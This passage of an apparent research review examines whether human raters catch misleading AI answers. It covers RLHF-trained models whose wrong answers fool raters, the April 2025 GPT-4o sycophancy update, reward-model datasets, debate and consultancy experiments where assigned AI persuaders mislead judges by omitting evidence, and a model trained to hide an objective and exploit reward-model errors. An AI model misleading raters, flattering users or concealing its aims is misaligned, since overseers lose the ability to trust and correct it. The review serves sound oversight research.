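The false approval rates cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of the failed problems can't explain the rise. The models gave correct answers about as often as before, but approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points. In the first setting, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

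The raters also didn't put less effort into checking the trained model's answers. Story raters used their full three minutes with both the original and the trained model. Program raters spent an average of 558 seconds on each of the trained model's programs, compared with 540 on the original model's, and wrote slightly more tests, yet made more mistakes. Both averages are close to the 600-second limit, so we can't tell from the study whether an hour per program would have exposed the errors. Wen and colleagues also list as a limitation that they did not vary the raters' ability, so the study doesn't test whether more expert raters would do better.

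The trained models' wrong answers looked better. The original story model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, while the trained one argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The trained coding model's programs had fewer of the obvious errors that raters looked for first, but their structure was harder to follow. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3 percent of the reference tests but failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's program passed only 26.8 percent of the reference tests but all of the rater's.

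Blind selection could produce that pattern, because rewarding programs for passing easy tests favors those that handle easy inputs, regardless of how they handle harder ones. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It did little better than chance on the RLHF model's programs, although a similar detector had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. This result is consistent with blind selection, because a model selected that way need not represent its answers as deceptive, but the detector could have failed for other reasons.

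### Rewarding true correctness

In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct and had people judge the results on 160 of the original 250 problems. Correctness improved, and the false approval rate rose much less than it had under the flawed rewards. The people rating programs also became better calibrated.

This is the best evidence in the study that more accurate ratings would help. For programs, the change is like replacing a rater who runs two easy tests with one who runs the full set. The comparison is less useful for stories because the new reward didn't depend on the argument at all, so training no longer favored persuasive arguments, and raters often answered that they were unsure. Training with a reward based on expert-checked arguments might still make wrong arguments more persuasive. Even for programs, the reference tests were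 better than any human rater is likely to be, so the result shows the effect of near-perfect ratings rather than of a realistic improvement.

### Missing stories in the training code

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind these results and found that the story model had rarely received enough of the story to answer, because the program cut the text to a small fraction of its length. They used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text contained enough information to identify the right answer, and it classified about 86 to 88 percent of examples as insufficient.

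The reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so it could not check quotations. Chandna and colleagues say the original paper doesn't mention this choice, although an appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the story. When they reran the code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time. If a model can't find the right answer and its judge can't recognize it, the model can raise its score only by arguing better.

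They then fixed one of the three settings, the story task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and asked the model to reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. In the original setup, it had gone from about 52 to about 50 percent.

To separate the effects of these changes, the researchers removed the stories again but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But the original pattern, in which the reward rose while correctness fell, did not return. This counts against their claim that the missing text alone caused the pattern. The older model or the original prompts apparently contributed too.

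The original authors replied that they had deliberately built the flaws into the reward to imitate poor supervision, and that they had never prompted, trained or rewarded the model to deceive people. They had withheld the story from the reward model because real raters with little time can't check a long text either. They added that common training software shortens long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still have this problem.

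The point about hurried raters has some merit, but a person with three minutes can at least look up one quotation, which this reward model couldn't do. The reply is also weaker on the shortened stories, because hiding the text from the model in training removes its chance to earn a reward by being right, rather than imitating a weak rater. This is a much harsher test than the "standard RLHF pipeline" that the paper set out to study.

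### What survives the reanalysis

The reanalysis disputes why the models became more misleading, but not the finding that raters approved more of the trained models' wrong answers. The results therefore support a narrower claim, that training can make a model's wrong answers more persuasive when the model can't find the truth and its reward doesn't depend on it. Something similar could happen with questions that are too hard for both the model and its raters. But the rise of about 24 points on the story task is not a good estimate of the effect of ordinary RLHF.

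The programming result is better supported. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (word fragments), which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. However, they did not retrain this model, and they did not expect these limits to explain most of the effect. The reward's weakness was also realistic, because the reward checked about as much as the raters did.

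Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study either, so we don't know how persuasive the repaired model's remaining errors are. If they became as persuasive as in the original study, the share of wrong answers that raters approve would rise from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. The repaired model went from 51 wrong answers in every 100 to 28, so raters would approve about 24 wrong answers before training and 20 after it. In the original setup, the number would have risen from about 22 to 35. Raters can therefore approve fewer wrong answers even when those answers are harder to catch, provided that training also makes the model right more often.

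Chandna and colleagues accept that, in general, optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. They say this has already happened in released products, but through training on feedback from users, which they distinguish from feedback from hired annotators.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Its responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

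OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from that week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer post on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and had changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

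This can happen even if the raters behind the main signal are as good as before. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while users' clicks score it 2 points above. If clicks make up a quarter of the total reward, the flattering answer scores 0.25 points lower overall. If they make up 40 percent, it scores 0.2 points higher. Better raters for the main signal would help only if they penalized flattery more heavily.

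OpenAI's automated evaluations before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It weighed the testers' impressions against the positive user data, released the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

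*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI for ignoring internal experts who had noticed a problem. It adds that the company never promised to stop using thumbs-up data as a reward. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, helps explain why OpenAI ignored the experts, noting that strange models are common during development, that it can be very hard to tell what is off about them, and that relying on qualitative judgment feels risky.

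OpenAI doesn't say how often the testers had felt the same about updates that turned out to be harmless, so we can't tell how much weight their warning deserved. But even if a tester's sense that a model feels off isn't enough to block a release, it can prompt the developer to have other people look for specific faults first, such as agreement with false beliefs. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behavior block a launch even when user data looks good.

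The case is good evidence that user approval can make a product worse, but weaker evidence about hired raters. The users who gave ratings were reading replies to their own messages, and nobody had selected or instructed them. OpenAI also changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. Its two posts report neither a count of false statements nor a training run without the thumbs-up reward. The experts tested the finished model, so the case also doesn't show what would have happened if they had supplied the ratings.

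### Preferences from specialists

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fact-checking and expert labels when raters prefer fluent wrong answers, and calibration tasks when raters' standards drift. To test this advice in training, researchers would have to keep the prompts, answers, model and training method the same and change only the ratings.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that combines several of the remedies. It contains more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 people. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics answers (the STEM part), experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages. Three to five people judged each pair of answers. The guidelines encouraged raters to check facts online but forbade them to use language models.

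Wang and colleagues trained reward models on different parts of the data and on older datasets, all starting from the same language model. They tested them on RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with incorrect ones and varies style separately from correctness. A pair is easy when the correct answer is longer or has more formatting, and hard when the incorrect answer is longer or has more formatting. JudgeBench is a second test of whether a model can identify correct answers.

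| Training data | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (older dataset) | 91.0% | 64.5% | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| HelpSteer3, general | 90.4% | 67.5% | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| HelpSteer3, STEM | 90.6% | 70.1% | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer3, code | 94.0% | 52.2% | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 86.5% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3, general, STEM and code | 92.1% | 71.1% | 79.9% | 73.7% |

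Wang and colleagues report that their best models beat results from the best older dataset by more than 5 points on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but each gain came from a different model. The multilingual model scored 5.1 points higher on RM-Bench but only 0.8 higher on JudgeBench, while the combined English model scored 2.6 points higher on RM-Bench and 5.1 higher on JudgeBench.

The STEM results are weak evidence that rater expertise helps. On hard pairs, the model trained on STEM ratings beat the one trained on general ratings by 2.6 points, though it had about a quarter as many comparisons to learn from. But the STEM and general parts contain different questions, so the raters' degrees may not explain the difference.

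The model trained on ratings from experienced software engineers did worst, scoring 52.2 percent on hard pairs, which is close to guessing. It also did worse on RM-Bench's programming questions than the model trained on STEM ratings (65.5 versus 68.5 percent). Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because they had asked the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. Comments and style matter in real software, but a reward model that learns them from a single overall preference can favor a well-presented program that doesn't work.

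The combined English model also remained sensitive to length. It preferred an incorrect answer to a correct one 15.4 percent of the time when both were concise, and 40.2 percent of the time when only the incorrect answer was long. For the multilingual model, the rate rose only from 15.3 to 21.7 percent, although its raters had qualified by fluency rather than subject knowledge. A different company supplied those raters, and the prompts and languages also differed, so the smaller increase has several possible explanations.

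Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings of each pair that agreed most, and dropped pairs where even those differed widely. Agreement among the remaining ratings was 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Because of this filtering, we can infer little from this score about how often the original raters agreed.

The researchers also used each of three reward models to train a language model by RLHF. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the language model's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the combined English reward model, 80.7 with one trained on the older HelpSteer2 data, and 69.8 with the multilingual one. The multilingual reward model was the least swayed by length but produced the smallest improvement, possibly because the test's automated judge also favors long answers. Wang and colleagues did not measure how many false statements the trained models made or how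 many of those statements people would approve, so these runs don't show whether specialist ratings made training reinforce fewer errors.

### Correct labels and reliability weights

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, come closer to changing only the quality of the ratings, but they don't use RLHF. They train a model to choose from a fixed list of answers, using labels from people of unequal reliability. Their method, also called REALM, treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess. Suppose an annotator has reliability r, the question has K possible answers, and the model gives answer y a probability of m(y). The probability that she chooses y is then

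$$\Pr(\text{she chooses } y) = r \cdot m(y) + (1-r) \cdot \frac{1}{K}$$

Training adjusts the model and the estimates of each annotator's reliability together, and labels from annotators with low estimated reliability have little influence. The method doesn't require anyone to know which labels are correct.

In one set of experiments, Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated three annotators and trained the same model on the same questions with either correct or partly wrong labels. The table shows results for their largest model on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question. The second column is based on the assumption that the annotators split the questions equally.

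| How often each annotator is right | Correct labels | Model accuracy, ordinary training | Model accuracy, REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 77.8% | not applicable |
| 90%, 90%, 10% | 63% | 75.1% | 77.7% |
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 50% | 52.0% | 76.5% |
| 90%, 10%, 10% | 37% | 26.3% | 76.5% |

With 63 percent of labels correct, the model did almost as well as with perfect labels, because training averaged out much of the error. With 37 percent correct, it was less accurate than its labels and much worse than guessing. The two bad annotators were right only 10 percent of the time on two-option questions, so the model learned their mistakes. Correcting labels therefore matters most on questions where a majority of raters make the same mistake.

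REALM's recovery in the last row is impressive but may not carry over to difficult questions. The two bad annotators would give the same answer 82 percent of the time, while the good one would agree with either of them only 18 percent. Based on the labels alone, the bad annotators would therefore seem more reliable. REALM probably favored the good one because the model already tended toward the right answers before this training. If the model and the other raters make the same mistake, REALM could instead learn to ignore the expert who is right.

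The experiments with real annotators had less extreme results. With one human label per comment, REALM raised a mid-sized model's accuracy at identifying personal attacks in Wikipedia comments from 84.7 to 92.4 percent. But Ghiasvand and colleagues had chosen the 150 most and 150 least accurate workers, so an ordinary workforce would probably benefit less. On a dataset whose raters were all trained and of similar quality, the method made almost no difference. Because REALM shifts influence from worse raters to better ones, it can't correct a mistake they all make.

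None of these studies compares two copies of a model trained by RLHF on the same answers, with ratings that differ only in the raters' expertise, time, tools or training. Wen and colleagues changed only the reward in their correctness experiment, but the better reward came from reference answers and tests, not from better raters. In the HelpSteer3 comparisons, the questions changed along with the raters, and REALM's best-controlled comparison used simulated people.

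A large developer could afford such an experiment. Chandna and colleagues needed eight graphics processors for about three days per run. Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' time at roughly $16 per judgment, and at that rate 10,000 expert comparisons would cost about $160,000. The researchers would also need a separate panel to judge both trained models' answers, including known errors, because the raters who supplied the training data might overlook the kinds of errors that training had rewarded.

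## Experiments with persuaders assigned to a wrong answer

The models that Wen and colleagues trained may never have represented their wrong answers as wrong, so we can't infer from the rise in false approvals how raters would do against a deliberate persuader who looks for what they miss. Other researchers have tested this by assigning a person or an AI system a wrong answer to argue for.

### One adviser who has read the source

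In an experiment called consultancy, a judge chooses between two answers to a question about a story that she can't read. A consultant who has the whole story argues for one of the answers, which is wrong half the time. The judge can question him but doesn't know whether he is arguing for the right answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed this as a worst case of RLHF, in which non-experts also have to judge a system that knows more than they do.

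Nineteen people, mostly undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as consultants and judges on difficult questions from *QuALITY*. In each round, the consultant could write up to 1,500 characters, up to 500 of them in quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge replied, stated how likely she thought each answer was to be correct, and decided whether to continue. In a second version, GPT-4 played the consultant.

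Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), with a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, and 21 paid judges. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another AI model picked the most persuasive. Both studies compared consultancy with debate, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers.

| | Human consultants (Michael and colleagues) | GPT-4 consultants (Michael and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo consultants (Khan and colleagues) |
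|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' accuracy in all consultancies | 74% | 80% | 78% |
| False approval rate when the consultant was wrong | 40% | 13% | about 33 to 44% |
| Judges' accuracy in debates | 84% | 78% | 88% |

The range in the last column comes from an analysis of judges' mistakes. Khan and colleagues' judges chose the wrong answer in 22 percent of consultancies, and in 74 percent of those cases they had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. If half of the consultants defended the wrong answer, judges accepted at least 33 percent of those wrong answers, and 44 percent if every mistake involved such a consultant.

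In 2023, GPT-4 was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. Judges were correct 87 percent of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74 percent when it defended the right one, perhaps because its false arguments were clumsy enough to recognize. A developer who had tested raters only against that model would have concluded that they were hard to fool. The two studies differ in too many ways for us to tell how much of the later increase came from the newer model and how much from selecting its most persuasive arguments.

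Most mistakes in both studies came from omissions. A consultant assigned a wrong answer could quote real passages that seemed to support it and deliberately avoid the ones that refuted it. Judges asked for contrary evidence, but when none appeared, they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or there was none to find. Fact-checking tools are more likely to miss this kind of error than any other.

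### Time and confidence in consultancy

Michael and colleagues let judges continue for as long as they wanted, at a small cost. If p was the probability that a judge finally gave to the correct answer and t was the number of times she had chosen to continue, her score was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

Raising p from 50 to 60 percent added about 0.26 points, enough to offset the penalty for five more rounds, so a judge who expected to learn something had a reason to continue. Consultancies with human consultants lasted 4.0 rounds on average, compared with 2.7 for debates. But a round of consultancy improved the judge's score by only 0.01 points on average before the 0.05-point penalty. The average final score was −1.24, worse than the −1 a judge would have earned by declaring the answers equally likely at the start and stopping.

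Those averages combine right and wrong consultants, so they don't show how long judges spent with the wrong ones. But on average, judges gained little from extra conversation when the same person chose all the evidence. Time helped readers in *QuALITY* because they could use it to read the story, which these judges couldn't do.

Judges were also too sure of themselves. In consultancies with human consultants, their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with 11 in debates. When at least 90 percent confident, they were overconfident in every version of the experiment. Below 90 percent, they were overconfident in consultancies and slightly underconfident in debates.

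*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited judges with either mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 to assess factual claims about the disease. Among mainstream judges who were wrong before the adviser spoke and still wrong afterwards, consultancy raised confidence by 20.0 percent and debate by 9.9 percent. If a developer sends only low-confidence ratings to a specialist, a persuader who makes raters more confident in their mistakes also keeps the specialist from seeing those mistakes.

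### Quotations, training and voting

In both consultancy experiments, software confirmed to human judges that quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues tested the effect of removing this check, but only with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The judge's accuracy was highest when consultants could only quote, and it fell when they could only argue, because those defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. Letting consultants add their own arguments to the quotations helped those defending the wrong answer. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that raters did best when they saw evidence without an AI's verdict or explanation.

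More rounds of questions, up to six, also made AI judges more accurate and consultants defending the wrong answer less persuasive. Khan and colleagues suspect that asking more questions made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant. Nobody varied the number of rounds for human judges. In the main experiment, each human judge questioned the consultant directly in some cases and in others read a transcript in which an AI model asked the questions. The results did not differ significantly between the two.

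Every human judge in that study had been trained. For a week, they answered 24 practice questions, saw the correct answers, and received a score that rewarded accurate confidence. After a second week of testing, the researchers dropped nine of the 30 judges because of low agreement with the others or weak written explanations. Michael and colleagues also showed judges the correct answer after every session. Training may have prevented many mistakes, but neither study could measure this because neither had an untrained group for comparison. Trained and selected judges still accepted at least a third of the wrong answers.

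Judges differed from one another much more when the consultant was wrong than when he was right, but these differences may not show a developer which people are hard to fool. Each judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment met only about 11 wrong consultants, so luck alone would typically move a judge's false approval rate up or down by about 15 percentage points.

Combining several people's verdicts raised accuracy by up to 10 points, even in consultancy. This gain may not mean that voting protects raters, because each judge saw a different transcript and each consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. Some of the pooled judges had therefore heard the case for the right answer and others the case for the wrong one. When an AI judge voted repeatedly on the same transcript, its accuracy fell by up to half a percentage point. That setup is closer to rating work, where a developer usually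 shows every rater the same answer.

### False labels and false explanations

A persuader can be effective without a conversation. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry and colleagues had people judge news headlines with feedback from an AI system. Some of this feedback was deliberately false, labeling a false headline as true or a true one as false, either with no reason or with an explanation written to support the label.

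False labels alone increased belief in false headlines by 0.71 units on the study's scale, and adding a deceptive explanation increased it by another 0.32. Both effects were larger for true headlines, where labels lowered belief by 1.72 units and explanations lowered it by another 0.72. A deceptive aid could therefore distort training both by getting wrong answers approved and by getting right ones rejected.

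Si and colleagues' participants also did badly when ChatGPT's explanations were wrong, but those errors were accidental. The results with deceptive explanations confirm that intentional falsehoods can mislead people too, and they separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the verdict. Hiding an AI assistant's verdict from raters while leaving its reasoning visible would therefore remove only part of the danger.

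### Wrong answers in a paid quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten two-option questions covering trivia, misleading puzzles and forecasts. Most of them chatted during the quiz with a partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that the partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

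| Partner | Accuracy when the partner argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Quiz takers without a partner got 70.2 percent right. Those with a human partner averaged the same across honest and dishonest advice, and those with Claude averaged 68.8 percent. The losses from dishonest advice offset the gains from honest advice, so people did no better on balance than if they had ignored the chat, even though they knew their partner might mislead them. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions, dishonest advice lowered accuracy from 75.3 to 57.8 percent.

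With each question, people became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow Claude's wrong advice, while their willingness to follow its right advice didn't fall significantly. If the trend was steady, they followed about 53 percent of its wrong advice on the first question and 39 percent on the tenth. Responses to human partners did not change. Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to discount Claude's advice after catching it defending an answer they knew was wrong.

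This is encouraging for raters who judge many answers from one system, provided that they sometimes know enough to spot a wrong one. It also gives a persuader a reason to stay honest on questions the rater can check. Claude was assigned at random to mislead, so it argued for wrong answers even on easy questions, where it lost credibility by doing so.

The researchers prohibited web searches and AI tools, so the quiz measures how well people resist persuasion without the aids that a rater might have. Many of the trivia questions would have been easy to look up, and a search engine might have removed most of Claude's advantage on those, but the experiment didn't test this.

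Claude's messages were about five times as long as those of human partners. Claude also used more words such as "completely" and "totally," and partners who used more of these words were more successful. In the researchers' statistical analysis, this was the only language feature that clearly accounted for part of Claude's advantage. They caution that these words may simply accompany other persuasive features. Still, the result suggests the same weakness that Hosking and colleagues found in crowdworkers, who reported fewer errors in assertive answers.

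### Persuasion about policy

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of AI and human persuaders, but nobody in it had to defend a false answer, so it tested persuasion rather than deception. AI models and people argued for positions on British policy, which a reasonable person can accept or reject. The 56 most skilled human persuaders were competitive debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Because these experts did the persuading, the study doesn't show whether expert judges would have resisted the arguments.

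The AI models moved opinions 6.0 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. After 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours studying and practicing against the AI that had beaten them, it was still 4.1 points ahead. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional canvassers did. These results measure an ability that a deceptive system could misuse, but raising money for a charity with true information is not a sign of dishonesty.

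The findings about accuracy are more relevant to raters. Hackenburg and colleagues ran an automated fact-checker on the conversations and asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up." These suspicions barely correlated with the share of claims that were inaccurate (0.05). The more claims people heard, the more they felt they had learned, whether the claims were accurate or inaccurate. Listeners in this setting had little ability to screen out falsehoods, even though nobody had told the persuaders to include any.

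The AI models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which left about 23 seconds to read, think about and check each claim. When the researchers limited the models to messages of about 50 words, sent at the speed of a human typist, the models made about 12 claims per conversation and were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Slowing a model down and shortening its answers may therefore help raters. However, the experiment changed speed and length together, and the restricted models still changed people's minds.

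Knowledge seemed to help a little. The AI models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew relatively more. The difference is small, the participants were ordinary survey respondents, and the result compares AI with human persuaders rather than measuring resistance to false claims. Unlike in the quiz, words expressing extreme certainty did not explain the AI's lead. Policy opinions may depend more on how much information the persuader gives, while a person guessing at a trivia question has little to go on besides the partner's confidence.

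### Catching human liars

Psychologists began studying whether people can recognize lies long before AI researchers did. In a typical experiment, some people lie and others tell the truth, and judges decide which is which without special equipment. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined the results of about 200 reports and found an average accuracy of 54 percent, where guessing would give 50.

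Judges recognized 61 percent of truths and 47 percent of lies. In the terms used for AI answers, their false approval rate was 53 percent. They tended to trust statements and approved true ones only slightly more often than false ones. This tendency serves people well outside the laboratory, where most statements are honest, but it would let a deliberate persuader win approval for more than half of their false statements.

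Professional experience hardly changes this. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) reviewed studies in which police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists averaged 55.5 percent accuracy, compared with 54.2 percent for students and other members of the public. More confident people were not noticeably more accurate. But the professionals were experienced with liars and weren't experts in the subject of the lie. A detective has no special way to tell that a statement about a painkiller is false, but a pharmacist may know that it is without noticing anything about the speaker.

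Training modestly improves lie detection. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 controlled studies and found that trained people were about a third of a standard deviation more accurate. They got better at recognizing lies but not truths. Courses about what people say, such as how much detail an account contains, worked better than courses about gestures or tone of voice. Simply telling trainees whether they had been right had only a small effect.

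The advantage of attending to content is encouraging for raters, who usually have only a text to judge. But the cues that work on people may not work on AI models. A person inventing a story may struggle to supply details, while a language model can produce them easily. A rater trained to trust detailed accounts could become easier for a model to mislead.

### A model trained to hide its aim

In the experiments so far, someone told the persuader which answer to defend. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, studied a model that had gained a lasting aim from training. The researchers first trained it on documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit those errors and not to admit doing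 so.

Four teams of researchers tried to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three of them could examine its internal workings and search its training data, and all three identified the hidden aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. All four teams had relevant expertise, so the fourth probably failed because it had less access. But only one team worked under this restriction, so its failure could also have been bad luck.

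A rater who reads only the answers is in the same position as the fourth team. The rater can see that a recipe oddly calls for chocolate, but a single reply doesn't show why, and the rater may reasonably put it down to taste. The other teams had training records and data on the model's internal activity, which gave them evidence the model had not chosen for them. This is the main difference from consultancy, where all the evidence came through the adviser. However, the teams were looking for a general aim, and the exercise did not measure how many individual wrong answers each would have approved.

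### What the persuaders couldn't do

Assigning consultants the wrong answer half the time makes an experiment easy to analyze, but it probably made them easier to catch, because they had to argue for weak answers as well as strong ones. A strategic model like the one Cotra describes would mislead raters only where it expected to succeed. Raters would also have much better reasons to trust a model that is right 95 percent of the time, so when it does mislead them, they may be less suspicious than judges who expect to be misled half the time.

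The exchanges were also short. Khan and colleagues limited each consultancy to 900 words, and the quiz had ten questions. A rater who works with the same model for months might learn its habits, as quiz takers began to do with Claude, or might come to rely on it. There is little evidence for either. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the AI models' average effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 points after five to ten months. But a rating enters the training data as soon as the rater gives it, so doubts she develops later won't change it.

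The most important limit of these experiments is that none trained a persuader against the judges after the judges had improved. Khan and colleagues came closest by selecting arguments that an AI model found persuasive. With stronger selection, consultants defending wrong answers became more persuasive, and an AI judge became less accurate. The selection was mild because it chose among arguments the consultant could already write and did not change the consultant itself. RLHF would repeat the process many thousands of times and adjust the model after each attempt. A fair test of, say, a new quotation tool would give it to the judges, retrain the consultant against them, and then measure the false approval rate.

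Researchers have examined some version of most remedies in these settings, except domain expertise. They have run controlled studies of training people to detect lies, and AI judges have benefited somewhat from extra rounds and verified quotations. But none of these experiments gave the same deliberate falsehoods to both subject specialists and laypeople. Consultancy judges are non-experts by design, the quiz and headline studies used members of the public, and professional lie catchers know about lying but not about the claims themselves.

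This gap is unfortunate because specialists have the best chance of defeating the tactic that worked in consultancy, where the consultant left out the passage that refuted him. A pharmacist, for example, already knows the daily limit that a misleading answer omits. The persuader would have to leave out something she doesn't know, such as a recent change in the guidelines, or make an argument so long that she stops checking it. An experiment could have pharmacists and laypeople question a consultant about medicines, with half of each group allowed to search the web. This would show whether a search engine lets laypeople notice the missing limit too.
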